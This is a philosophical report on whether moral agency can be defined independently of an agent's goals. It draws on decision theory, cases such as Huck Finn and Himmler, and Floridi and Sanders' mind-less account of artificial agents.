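# Defining moral agency independently of an agent's utility function

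## What is a moral agent, and what is a utility function?

A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge as right or wrong, and who can answer for what it does. Healthy adult humans are the standard case. Babies, dogs and thunderstorms can all cause harm, but few people think that they do wrong. Philosophers use the term for those who have duties and can deserve praise or blame, and they argue over whether companies, some animals and some machines also qualify. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a utility function describes in numbers what a being wants. The question for this report is whether a definition of moral agency has to mention the being's goals.

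Two nurses on the same night ward have the same training and understand equally well what pain is, what a patient has a right to, and why it is wrong to leave someone suffering for nothing. One brings painkillers as soon as a patient asks. The other enjoys making patients wait and lies about it in the notes. People would ordinarily call both of them moral agents. Blaming the second nurse requires this, because the blame depends on the nurse having understood the situation and gone ahead anyway. If being cruel meant that someone was not a moral agent, we could not blame the cruelest people any more than we can blame babies or thunderstorms.

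*Collectives and moral agency* (Haksar, 1998) draws the same distinction by contrasting a two-year-old with Stalin. We tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and we may even punish it if that does some good, but nobody thinks the child would deserve to suffer in hell. Haksar writes that Stalin might deserve it, assuming he was a moral agent in Kant's sense (roughly, a rational being that can govern itself by principles), and Stalin's wickedness does not count against that assumption.

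Part of the trouble is that the word "moral" has two senses, which Frankena (1973), in *Ethics*, distinguishes by their opposites. It can mean morally good, the opposite of "immoral", or "pertaining to morality", the opposite of "nonmoral". The phrases "moral problem" and "moral agent" both use the second sense, so the cruel nurse can be an immoral person and still be a moral agent.

### What the definitions require

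Philosophers agree much more on clear cases of moral agency than on its definition. Jen Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) calls moral agency a slippery concept and collects rival accounts of it. Haksar defines moral agents as "those expected to meet the demands of morality", and adds that they are accountable, have duties, and are open to praise and blame. Gary Watson defines a moral agent as one who "can, to a significant extent, act effectively and competently in moral matters", and adds autonomy (self-government) and accountability (answering to others). Semler objects that neither account makes clear which of the added features belong to moral agency itself. Haksar does not say whether a being needs all of them, and Watson does not say whether autonomy and accountability are part of the status or only things a competent person happens to need.

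Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, looks for what the existing definitions have in common and finds three features. Moral agents can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong; others expect them to keep to moral standards; and they are responsible and accountable for what they do. Brey calls this the standard conception. To "expect" here means to think that someone ought to behave a certain way, not to predict that they will. Colleagues who know the cruel nurse well may predict another night of cruelty and still think the nurse ought to behave better.

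In Brey's view, the third feature follows from the other two, because we hold people responsible on the grounds that they can act morally and we expect them to. But the definitions probably don't all pick out the same beings, as they would if Brey were right. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that we expect small children to follow basic moral rules, and that what they do can be wrong, although neither morality nor law treats them as fully responsible. Semler also discusses Lennie, the cognitively impaired man in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who kills animals and finally a human being without meaning to. Lennie knows, up to a point, that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks he did act wrongly but is not accountable for it.

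One could object that there is only one status, responsibility, which comes in degrees, and that Lennie and the child have a little of it. Semler answers that responsibility does come in degrees, but that a being either is or is not the sort of thing whose acts can be wrong. This reply shows that whether a being can do wrong and whether we can blame it are different questions. But it gives little help in deciding when a growing child's acts start to count as wrong, and Semler grants that the boundary is vague.

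Another of Semler's cases proves less. Someone forces a man called Kanav to steal a coworker's dog, so the theft is wrong but Kanav is not to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being a responsible agent in general, which is a matter of having certain powers, from being responsible for a particular use of them. Kanav is still a moral agent, because coercion removes only his responsibility for the theft.

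Moral competence is also distinct from accountability. Semler describes some machine ethicists who want to build moral competence into machines and leave aside whether the machines are moral agents. A program that reliably picks the fairest way to allocate hospital beds would be morally competent, at least judged by its results, but it would be odd to resent it for a bad allocation. Psychopaths may be an example of the reverse. On one description, they know which acts are wrong but cannot properly appreciate why. Semler thinks such a person is not fully responsible, whereas Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, is inclined to call psychopaths bad people and hold them responsible. If Nailer is right, a being can be accountable while lacking a good part of moral competence.

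Nailer also explains how the definitions fit together. Moral agents have certain abilities, these make certain actions possible, and certain responses to the agent are therefore appropriate. Watson's definition begins from the abilities and Haksar's from the responses. The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan, whom Nailer quotes, covers all three. He says that moral agents can work out what morality requires and can "freely choose or fail to choose" to do it, so it is fair to hold them accountable. Nailer finds this too narrow because it leaves out groups, makes everyday moral decisions sound like exercises in applying impartial principles, and implies that there are no moral agents if nobody has free will. But the words "or fail to choose" are worth keeping because they make the definition explicitly cover the cruel nurse.

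Small differences in wording can change who counts as a moral agent. Watson writes that a moral agent *can* act competently. Without the "can", only people who behave well would qualify. Brey writes at one point that an agent is a moral agent when moral considerations guide its intentions and actions. Read strictly, this would exclude the cruel nurse, but Brey cannot mean it strictly, having just explained that we hold normal adults accountable when they act immorally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* describes morality, in the normative sense, as a code that anyone who meets certain conditions of intellect and will would accept, and it counts a person who meets those conditions as a moral agent. A person can accept a code and still break it, as the cruel nurse perhaps does, but a being that would never accept the code, however well it understood it,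 does not fit this definition so easily.

Semler offers a reasonable working definition of a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, which is roughly a being that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action, such as the fact that a patient is in pain. Semler names four capacities that a moral agent needs, and good character is not one of them.

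### Agents and patients

An agent, in the philosophical sense, is a being that acts, and only some agents are moral agents. Brey gives the example of John, who drinks a glass of milk because he fears that he is dehydrated and believes that the milk will help. This is an action because John's own states of mind explain it, whereas blinking when sand blows into his eye is mere behaviour. Nailer classes rocks and molecules as non-agents, infants and chickens as agents but not moral agents, and ordinary adults as moral agents.

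A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, uses the word "recipient" for a being to which others owe consideration for its own sake. Kantians hold that only persons are moral agents or recipients, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians, who judge actions by the welfare they produce, hold that every being that can feel is a recipient, so for them a dog is a moral patient but not a moral agent.

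Haksar thinks a moral agent must also be a moral patient, unless we stretch "moral agent" to cover robots and corporations. Semler reports that most philosophers take moral agents to be a subset of moral patients, but sees no immediately obvious reason why they must be, and warns against building the assumption into the definition. The warning seems right, because whether a being can do wrong is a separate question from whether others can wrong it, and any link between the two needs an argument.

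### Goals in numbers

Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains, decision theorists now mostly use it as a measure of preference. Giving one outcome a higher utility than another for some person means only that the person prefers it. The preference need not be selfish. Someone who would die to save their child has a utility function that assigns a higher number to the child's survival than to their own.

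The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) builds such a function from three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Any three numbers in the right order will record that ranking, but they won't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or hardly better than Amsterdam. To find out, offer the traveller a lottery ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and adjust the probability until the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and a certain trip to Bangkok. Suppose this happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Now set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the ticket is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up:

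(1/4 × 0) + (3/4 × 1) = 3/4

Because the traveller is indifferent between the ticket and Bangkok, Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4. The function *u* is now complete, and it determines the traveller's preferences between other options. For example, a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2, so the traveller prefers Bangkok to the toss.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we double every number and add 3, Amsterdam gets 3, Bangkok 4.5 and Cardiff 5. The ticket is now worth (1/4 × 3) + (3/4 × 5) = 4.5, still the same as Bangkok. Because probabilities add up to 1, any gamble with expected utility E on the old scale has 2E + 3 on the new one, so the ranking of gambles doesn't change. So *u* and 2*u* + 3 describe the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. The same is true for any positive multiplier and any added constant.

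Changing the utilities can change which choice is best, even if the outcomes stay in the same order. In an example from *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has utility 10, staying dry with one has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the order is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The relative distances between the utilities are therefore meaningful, although the scale's starting point and unit size are arbitrary.

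Why suppose that a being's preferences fit this pattern at all? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in 1944, with a theorem about preferences over gambles. It uses four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the being prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
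- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in A's place in a gamble, with everything else unchanged, never makes the gamble worse.

A being's preferences over all gambles on a finite set of outcomes meet the four conditions if and only if there is a function *u* for which the being always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This *u* is unique except for the rescaling just described.

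Real people do not always meet the conditions. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices in which many people take a certain $2,400 over a gamble that offers a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so this pair of preferences violates Independence and no utility function fits it. These people are surely still moral agents, so moral agency does not require a utility function in the strict sense. For human beings, such a function is at best an idealisation. Even for a being that meets the conditions, the theorem shows only that a utility function can describe its preferences, not that it has numbers in its head.

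The four conditions also leave open what an agent prefers. Suppose that three things could happen to a patient on the ward: relief at once, relief after an hour, or no relief all night. The kind nurse's utilities for these are 1, 3/4 and 0. The cruel nurse has the reverse preferences, with utilities 0, 1/4 and 1. The second set is 1 − *u*, which multiplies *u* by a negative number, so it is not a rescaling of the first and represents the opposite preferences. But if the kind nurse's preferences meet the four conditions, so do the cruel nurse's, because each condition still holds when the whole ordering is reversed. By this standard the two are equally rational. The zero point of a utility scale is also arbitrary, so a negative utility does not mean that an outcome is morally bad. Without further assumptions, one cannot compare the two nurses' scales to find out whether one wants suffering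 more than the other wants relief.

On the ordinary view, both nurses are moral agents, which suggests that moral agency does not depend on having the kinder utility function. But these are only two cases, and they are similar because both nurses care, one way or the other, about what happens to patients. A utility function can assign numbers to anything, including grains of sand, prime numbers and the colour of the sky. If a being's goals take the form of a utility function, does being a moral agent put any limit on which function it can have?

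## What would make a definition independent of an agent's goals?

We can write a definition of moral agency as a function, M(*c*, *u*), that equals 1 if a being is a moral agent and 0 if it isn't. Here *u* is the being's utility function and *c* is everything else about it, including what it knows, how well it reasons, what it remembers and its situation. The two nurses on the ward have roughly the same *c* and opposite *u*, and on the ordinary view M is 1 for both.

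### Three grades of independence

"Independent of *u*" could mean several things. Call a utility function good or bad according to whether it would be good or bad to want what it ranks highly. Many are neither, such as one that only counts grains of sand. From weakest to strongest, a definition can then have:

- Weak independence: some beings with good goals and some with bad goals meet the definition. In symbols, M(*c*₁, *u*₁) = 1 for some good *u*₁, and M(*c*₂, *u*₂) = 1 for some bad *u*₂. The two beings may differ in *c* as well.
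- Value-neutrality: the verdict may depend on non-moral features of a being's goals, such as their complexity, but never on whether they are good or bad. One way to write this is M(*c*, *u*) = f(*c*, n(*u*)), where n(*u*) records only features that *u* shares with its opposite, 1 − *u*.
- Full independence: exchanging one utility function for another, with everything else held fixed, never changes the verdict. In symbols, M(*c*, *u*) = M(*c*, *u*′) for every *c*, *u* and *u*′.

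A definition could exclude every agent with bad goals without using the word "good". Whether a goal is good presumably depends on its content, so someone could list everything that decent people want, in words like "less pain" and "fewer broken promises", and require a moral agent to want those things. The formula for value-neutrality prevents this by requiring n(*u*) to be the same for *u* and 1 − *u*. The two nurses' utility functions are opposites in this sense. They are equally complex and both concern patients in pain, but they rank outcomes in opposite orders.

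A definition can be weakly independent without being value-neutral. Suppose a definition requires a moral agent to care at least a little about someone else's welfare for its own sake. A gangster who orders murders and dotes on his daughter would qualify, so some people with bad goals are moral agents. But a gangster who loved nobody would not qualify, even if he understood equally well what murder is, because the definition makes a minimum amount of goodness a requirement for agency.

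Nailer's account of basic moral agency shows how a definition can be value-neutral without being fully independent. For Nailer, a basic moral agent is able to act out of good or ill will, which he analyses as the ability to have desires about other beings' mental states. Wanting a patient's pain to stop and wanting it to continue are both such desires. If a moral agent must actually have such desires, both nurses qualify, but a being that cares only about grains of sand does not, whatever it understands. If the agent only needs the *ability* to have them, the requirement arguably belongs to *c*, and the definition may be fully independent after all.

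Full independence implies value-neutrality, since a definition that ignores *u* also ignores whether *u* is good. Value-neutrality implies weak independence, as long as at least one being with good or bad goals qualifies. For example, if M(*c*, *u*) = 1 for the kind nurse, then M(*c*, 1 − *u*) = 1 for a nurse with the same *c* and the reverse preferences. Value-neutrality seems to be enough for blaming cruel people on the same terms as everyone else. It is less clear why anyone would need full independence, unless they want to apply the concept to beings whose goals are nothing like ours.

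A definition can be fully independent of an agent's goals and still be a bad one, because a useful definition also has to exclude the right things. "Everything is a moral agent" is fully independent, since M is 1 whatever *u* is, but it counts a thermostat as a moral agent. "Anything heavier than forty kilograms is a moral agent" is also fully independent, but it excludes the wrong things.

### A precedent in theories of autonomy

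Philosophers have had a similar argument about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career, and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, as she seems to. Such theories are called procedural or "content-neutral", because any preference can qualify if the person formed it, or holds it, in the right way. Strongly substantive theories limit the preferences themselves, so a preference for subservience can't be autonomous however much she reflects on it. Weakly substantive theories don't limit preferences directly but require something else of value, such as self-respect.

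The match with moral agency is loose, since a strongly substantive theory of autonomy might rule out servility but not cruelty. But the same temptation exists in both debates. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath, 1998) contrasts two views. On the first, any values are consistent with autonomy if one accepts them on one's own. On the second, autonomy requires the capacity to revise one's values in the light of objective ones. That capacity sounds like part of *c*, but on Reath's description, someone who holds the second view would take morally flawed values as a sign that the person lacks autonomy. A definition of moral agency could go wrong in the same way if it mentioned only abilities, but the people applying it inferred from bad goals that an ability was missing. They would then exclude the cruel nurse for being cruel, even though the definition doesn't mention cruelty.

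### What the exchange assumes

We can test a definition for full independence by taking a being that counts as a moral agent, keeping *c* fixed, replacing *u* with another utility function, and seeing whether the verdict changes. This exchange test assumes that *c* can stay the same while *u* changes.

In real people, what they care about and what they are good at recognising develop together. A nurse who has spent ten years looking out for pain will be better at recognising it than one who never cared. We can avoid this problem by swapping the goals at a single moment, so that the kind nurse wakes up tomorrow with the same memories and skills but wants the opposite. The nurse's knowledge may change over the following years, because people learn about what they attend to, but the test only concerns the nurse immediately after the swap.

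Attitudes about one's own preferences are harder to handle. Suppose we exchange the Deferential Wife's wish to serve for a wish to run her own life, but keep her wholehearted approval of serving. She no longer identifies with what she wants, so on Frankfurt's account her new preference isn't autonomous, and a theory that was supposed to allow any content fails the exchange test. The sensible response is to exchange her approval along with the preference, and to keep only her capacity to reflect in *c*. Compassion raises a similar problem because it is partly a way of noticing things and partly a way of wanting them. If nobody could recognise cruelty as wrong without also wanting, at least slightly, to avoid it, then no exchange could remove the wish and leave the recognition.

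Some combinations of *c* and *u* may therefore be impossible. Few are if the orthogonality thesis is true, since it claims that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. But suppose that fully understanding morality always made a being good. A definition that required only full understanding would still pass the exchange test for every combination that could exist. It would fail weak independence, though, because every moral agent would be good. The ordering of the three grades holds only if bad goals can be combined with the abilities a moral agent needs.

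Telling *c* and *u* apart from the outside is also a practical problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that there is no unique way to split a being's behaviour into a method of planning and a set of preferences. For example, the kind nurse brings relief at once because that outcome has the highest utility on the nurse's scale. Someone with the cruel nurse's utilities who planned so badly that they always picked the outcome with the lowest utility would also bring relief at once. They would do so every night, so watching for longer wouldn't distinguish them from the kind nurse.

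Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even a reasonable preference for simplicity is not enough to separate the true explanation of a being's behaviour from others that would lead to very bad results if someone acted on them. Some assumption about what the being is likely to want, or how it is likely to err, has to come from elsewhere. But they also speak of a *true* way of splitting the behaviour, so their result limits what we can infer from behaviour and doesn't show that *c* and *u* are unreal. M(*c*, *u*) can be a good definition even if it is hard to apply to a being we know little about.

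### Whose morality?

A moral agent can act for moral reasons, but which reasons count as moral depends on the standard used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the definition of morality separates a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code that some society, group or individual actually accepts. In the normative sense, it is the code that all rational people would accept under certain conditions, even if nobody ever has. The term "moral agent" therefore has a fixed reading, on which the agent must be able to grasp a single standard, and a relative reading, on which it can have any code of its own.

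Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) has the best cases for thinking about this, although the paper is about sympathy and doesn't set out to define moral agency. Bennett calls a morality bad if he deeply disapproves of its principles. He argues that a person with a bad morality still has a morality, if they sincerely accept its principles and see acting well as living up to them.

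In Mark Twain's novel, Huck Finn is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery, and his conscience torments him about it. He grew up in rural Missouri, where people treat slaves as ordinary property, and he has never questioned this. He believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Every reason he can think of favors turning Jim in, and he sets off in a canoe to do it. Then Jim calls him the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says white, and he concludes that he has been weak and wicked.

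Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, put his principles first. He praised his generals for seeing the mass killings through while remaining "decent fellows". When his doctor protested at the plan to murder the Jews, Himmler agreed that it would cause much suffering and said it would be a great burden for him. He had nausea and stomach convulsions, which the doctor attributed to inner conflict. Bennett calls Himmler's morality "sick, bad, wicked", but thinks it was plainly a morality.

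On the relative reading, Huck and Himmler are both moral agents. Their cases also show that a person's code isn't the same as their utility function, at least if the function describes what they are disposed to choose. Huck chose to act against his code. If a person's code and utility function were identical, nobody could do wrong by their own standards except by mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, makes a related point in *Morality as Fixed Computation*, on the website Read the Sequences. He compares two calculators on which someone presses "2 + 3". One works out 2 + 3 and can get it wrong, while the other works out what it will itself display, so any answer it gives is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that people asking what is right are like the first calculator. They are asking a fixed question rather than "What do I want?" The fixed question is roughly how to keep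 people from getting hurt and how everyone can have more fun, along with about a thousand other things.

Yudkowsky argues for this by imagining a machine built to satisfy its programmer. Twenty units of something the programmer weakly wants are worth 20 to the machine, and thirty units of something the programmer strongly wants are worth 60. If the weakly wanted thing is hard to get, the machine does best by making the programmer strongly want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. Most of us would be horrified by this, which suggests that we don't think an outcome is good whenever someone wants it and gets it. On this view, replacing the kind nurse's utility function with the cruel one's changes what the nurse wants but not what is right. But Yudkowsky's question comes from a human starting point, and he doesn't claim that every rational being would ask it. His standard is fixed but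 not universal, so it is weaker than the encyclopedia's normative sense.

The relative reading has trouble with what Huck does next. He decides that since doing right and doing wrong feel equally bad, he will stop bothering and do "whichever come handiest at the time". On Bennett's reading, Huck can't imagine any morality except the one he grew up with, so he gives up morality altogether. If a moral agent must have a code of its own, Huck is no longer one, and anyone else could escape blame the same way. The encyclopedia's entry describes morality in the normative sense as a system that no rational person can quit. The right fix for the relative reading seems to be to require only the *ability* to hold a code, which Huck still has.

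It is also unclear what counts as a morality on the relative reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a guide to behaviour counts as a person's morality only if they would be willing for others to follow it. This excludes the code of a cheat who wants everyone else to be honest, but not the code of a being that wants only paperclips, since it would want everyone else to make paperclips too. According to the same entry, everything societies regard as a morality includes some concern with avoiding harm to at least some people. If we made that a requirement, the definition would no longer be value-neutral, because a being with a purely cruel code would have no morality and so could not be a moral agent.

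The philosopher Gilbert Harman goes further and makes what someone ought to do depend on their reasons for doing it. *What Is Moral Relativism?* (Harman, 1978) defends the view that two people can be subject to different moral demands with no deeper shared demand to explain the difference. People drive on the left in England and on the right in France, but one rule, to follow local law and custom, explains both, so this isn't an example. In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes asking students whether it would be wrong for invulnerable Martians to harm us if they didn't care about humans and had no reason to refrain. Some students say no. Others say yes but change their minds when Harman reminds them that the Martians have no reason to refrain. A third group refuses to accept that the Martians could have no moral reason to refrain.

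If reasons come from what a being cares about, then our moral demands apply to the Martians only if their goals are kind enough. They could still be moral agents under some code of their own, but "moral agent by our standards" would not be value-neutral. The classroom exchanges offer little support for this view of reasons. Harman gives no numbers, and someone who thinks reasons don't depend on what a being cares about would reject the supposition that the Martians have no reason at all. If a patient's pain is a reason for anyone not to cause it, then the Martians have a reason and ignore it.

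The fixed reading has a problem too, because we may not have the right standard ourselves. Bennett points out that people can't coherently call their own morality bad, but he is sure that his could be improved. If a moral agent had to hold the correct code, there might not be any moral agents. On Semler's account, a moral agent doesn't need a correct moral theory, only some sense of what falls within morality, which probably includes being able to tell a moral rule from a convention.

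Himmler seems to meet this standard, since he treated his victims' suffering as something that needed a justification. Bennett's other example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, seems to meet it too, though Bennett considers his morality worse than Himmler's. Edwards held that sinners deserve to be tortured forever and that the saved will enjoy the sight. He shows little sign of pity, but he argued carefully that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and that a crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad. A person can evidently reason about desert and proportion and still reach monstrous conclusions.

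The fixed reading fits better with how we blame people. We blame Himmler because of what his victims suffered, and their suffering counted against his actions whether or not his moral code gave it enough weight.

### Test cases

A definition has to fit the cases that nearly everyone agrees on. Disputed cases are less useful for refuting definitions, but they show what supporters of each one must accept.

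| Case | Moral agent? | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Agreed: yes | The standard case |
| Knowing torturer | Agreed: yes | Has bad goals and knows that the torture is wrong |
| Sincere fanatic | Disputed | Does terrible things that their own code requires |
| Indifferent maximiser of paperclips | Disputed | Understands morality and gives it no weight |
| Person blind to moral reasons | Disputed | Is intelligent but cannot see why cruelty is wrong |
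| Infant | Agreed: no | Has wants but no moral concepts |
| Dog | Agreed: no | Acts, and can be a moral patient |
| Corporation | Disputed | Makes decisions but has no feelings of its own |
| Thermostat | Agreed: no | Reacts to its surroundings and does nothing else |

The paperclip maximiser is a stock example from discussions of AI. Its utility function is the number of paperclips that exist, so it is indifferent between two outcomes with equal numbers of paperclips, even if everyone is happy in one and in agony in the other. It isn't cruel, because it would gain nothing from the agony. This makes it a better test of full independence than the torturer. If we give the kind nurse the torturer's goals, a value-neutral definition must still count the nurse as a moral agent. With the maximiser's goals, a value-neutral definition can either include or exclude the nurse, because caring about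 nobody is different from wanting them to suffer, but a fully independent definition must still include the nurse.

The agreed cases are still open to some argument at the edges. Nailer tentatively says that basic moral agency begins at about eighteen months and thinks that a few animal species may have it, so a toddler is a harder case than a newborn. Semler notes that some philosophers use "agent" broadly enough to include bacteria and simple learning programs, but few would say that a bacterium does wrong.

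People who disagree about a case may disagree about the facts or about the standard. In Haksar's example of robots, one person denies that they are moral agents because they have no inner life, another replies that future robots might have one, and a third thinks an inner life isn't necessary. Only the first two could settle their argument by learning more about robots. Disagreements about corporations and other collectives are mostly about the standard. People do say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poor countries. On a view Haksar traces to David Hume, blame requires only that harmful conduct come from a lasting character, which an institution can have. On a Kantian view, that isn't enough, because an institution cannot deserve to suffer for what it did.

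## Is it enough that an agent's actions can do good or harm?

The simplest way to keep goals out of a definition of moral agency is to look only at what a being's actions can do to others. Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend such a definition in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They argue that a moral agent doesn't need free will, mental states or responsibility, a view they call "mind-less morality". By their definition, a company, a rescue dog and a spam filter can all be moral agents.

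### Choosing what to observe

Floridi and Sanders think people disagree about what an agent is partly because they describe things at different levels of abstraction without noticing. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables, and an observable is a variable together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. Suppose we overhear three people discussing something we can't see. Anne, a collector, mentions its anti-theft device and its single owner. Ben, who tinkers with machines, says the engine isn't original. Carole, an economist, mentions the price of spare parts. They are probably talking about a car, and each can describe it correctly with a different set of observables.

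At a very abstract level, a person called Jan is an agent simply because Jan has effects on other things. But so does an earthquake, so Floridi and Sanders look for a level with more detail. They treat a system as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and they set three conditions for being an agent:

- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other.
- Autonomy: the system can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it.
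- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

"Autonomy" here means much less than self-government. A pendulum watched through a video camera for thirty seconds counts as autonomous because it keeps swinging without a push, but it isn't interactive or adaptable. A rock has none of these three features, and a human being has all of them.

Their most useful example is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built out of matchboxes and beads to learn noughts and crosses. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position it might face, and the beads in a box stand for the moves it can make from there. To choose a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes one bead for each move it made, but doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win. After enough games, Menace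 never loses.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what we observe. We can't see it adapt in a single game, but over a whole tournament we see its play improve, so it meets all three conditions. If we can also look inside the boxes, we find that the operator always follows the same rule, drawing a bead at random, and only the contents of the boxes change. At this level Menace isn't adaptable, so it isn't an agent.

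The same thing might happen to us. If a neuroscientist could observe every brain state that matters for learning, human learning might also turn out to be a fixed rule applied to changing contents. Floridi and Sanders avoid this result by requiring a level at which humans count as moral agents, since humans are the standard case. They also say that we can compare levels by how informative or coherent the resulting descriptions are, so the choice of level isn't arbitrary. But we then need some idea of who the moral agents are before we can choose the level.

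### From agents to moral agents

Floridi and Sanders call an action "morally qualifiable" if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such actions. They imagine two agents, H and W, working in a hospital. Both record information about a patient, make flexible decisions, and revise their procedures after successes and failures. H kills the patient and W cures her, so both are moral agents under this definition. We then learn that one is human and the other is artificial. Floridi and Sanders argue that if we couldn't tell which was which, we have to accept that artificial agents can be moral agents.

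They use a threshold to determine separately whether a moral agent is a good one. A threshold function takes the values of the observables and returns a number, and people agree in advance on a tolerance that this number shouldn't exceed. An agent is morally good if all its actions stay within this tolerance, and morally evil if at least one exceeds it.

One of their examples is a futuristic hospital thermostat that monitors the patients' well-being as well as the temperature, and can revise its own criteria for operating. Its threshold function is the distance between the patients' actual well-being and the well-being they want. To see how this works, suppose that there is one patient and that we record two things each night: comfort, on a scale from 0 to 10, and hours of sleep. The patient wants a comfort of 9 and 8 hours of sleep. If the actual values are *x* and *y*, the distance is

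*d* = √((9 − *x*)² + (8 − *y*)²)

This example compares two thermostats over ten nights, with a tolerance of 2. With thermostat A, the patient has a comfort of 8 and sleeps for 8 hours every night, so *d* is always 1 and A is morally good. With thermostat B, the patient has the desired comfort of 9 and 8 hours of sleep for nine nights, so *d* is 0. On the tenth night, B overheats the room, comfort falls to 6 and the patient sleeps for 4 hours. Then *d* = √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is above the tolerance, so B is morally evil. Both are moral agents because both can make the patient better or worse off.

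B did better on average, with a mean distance of 0.5 compared with 1 for A. If we had used the mean over ten nights as the threshold function, with a tolerance of 0.8, B would be good and A evil. Floridi and Sanders allow this kind of choice between threshold functions. They had earlier judged an email filter's action bad if it misfiled any message, but for a filter that keeps learning they prefer to set a maximum percentage of errors.

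### Where a moral standard enters

This definition is fully independent of the agent's goals. None of the three conditions refers to its goals, and an action can do good or harm whatever its motive. Suppose an engineer changes only thermostat A's goal, from keeping patients comfortable to making them miserable. The thermostat can still sense, change state, learn and affect patients, so it is still a moral agent. This assumes that "capable" means *able to*, not *likely to*. An agent whose only goal was to be left alone might never affect anyone, but it would still be a moral agent because it could.

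An agent's goals affect whether it is rated good or evil only through its actions. A thermostat whose goal was to make people miserable, but which planned so badly that everyone slept well, would be morally good for as long as its actions had that effect.

The definition depends on the observer's level of abstraction, *l*, which M(*c*, *u*) leaves out, so we should write M(*c*, *u*, *l*). Changing *l* can change the result, as it does for Menace, although changing *u* never does.

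Moral standards come in at two points. The first is the choice of threshold and tolerance, which people set and which Floridi and Sanders acknowledge takes ethical judgement. This choice only affects whether an agent is good or evil. The second is the phrase "moral good or evil" in the definition itself, where the standard can change who counts as a moral agent. Menace only plays noughts and crosses, so Floridi and Sanders need what they call "a little contrivance" to make it morally relevant. They imagine that something like it supplies the opponent in a computer game, and that it is unethical if it still loses after a reasonable time to learn, because the game might then fail in the market. Many people would call that a bad product rather than a moral failing.

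In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) had already defined an evil action as one that can damage its patient's welfare "severely and unnecessarily". They chose "damage" over "harm" so that the patient wouldn't need a nervous system. If a database can be the victim of evil, then nearly anything a program does could be good or evil, and nearly every agent is a moral agent. If only beings that feel can be victims, Menace probably isn't a moral agent. Either way, the definition of moral agency is still fully independent of goals, because the standard applies to what happens to the patient and ignores what the agent wants.

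### Four objections and their replies

Floridi and Sanders expect people to object that artificial agents lack purposes, intentions, freedom or responsibility.

The paper leaves goal-directed behaviour out of its conditions for moral agency so that they can also cover groups and organisations, where good or harm can result from many small interactions. Adding it wouldn't separate humans from machines, because software can also pursue goals and revise how it pursues them.

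The objection about intentions is that a moral agent must mean to do what it does and be aware of doing it. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has guaranteed access to another being's mental states, so we should rely on what we can observe. They think whether an agent means to play the "moral game" matters only later, when we ask if it is responsible. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) gives a good answer to the point about access, which is that we never feel another person's pain directly either, yet that pain is central to our moral judgements. So intentions can matter even if they are hard to detect.

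Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic, and that they could have acted differently if they had chosen differently. Non-determinism seems too weak a test of freedom, because Menace's moves depend on random draws and nobody would call that freedom. The second claim presupposes that the system makes choices, which the objector doubts.

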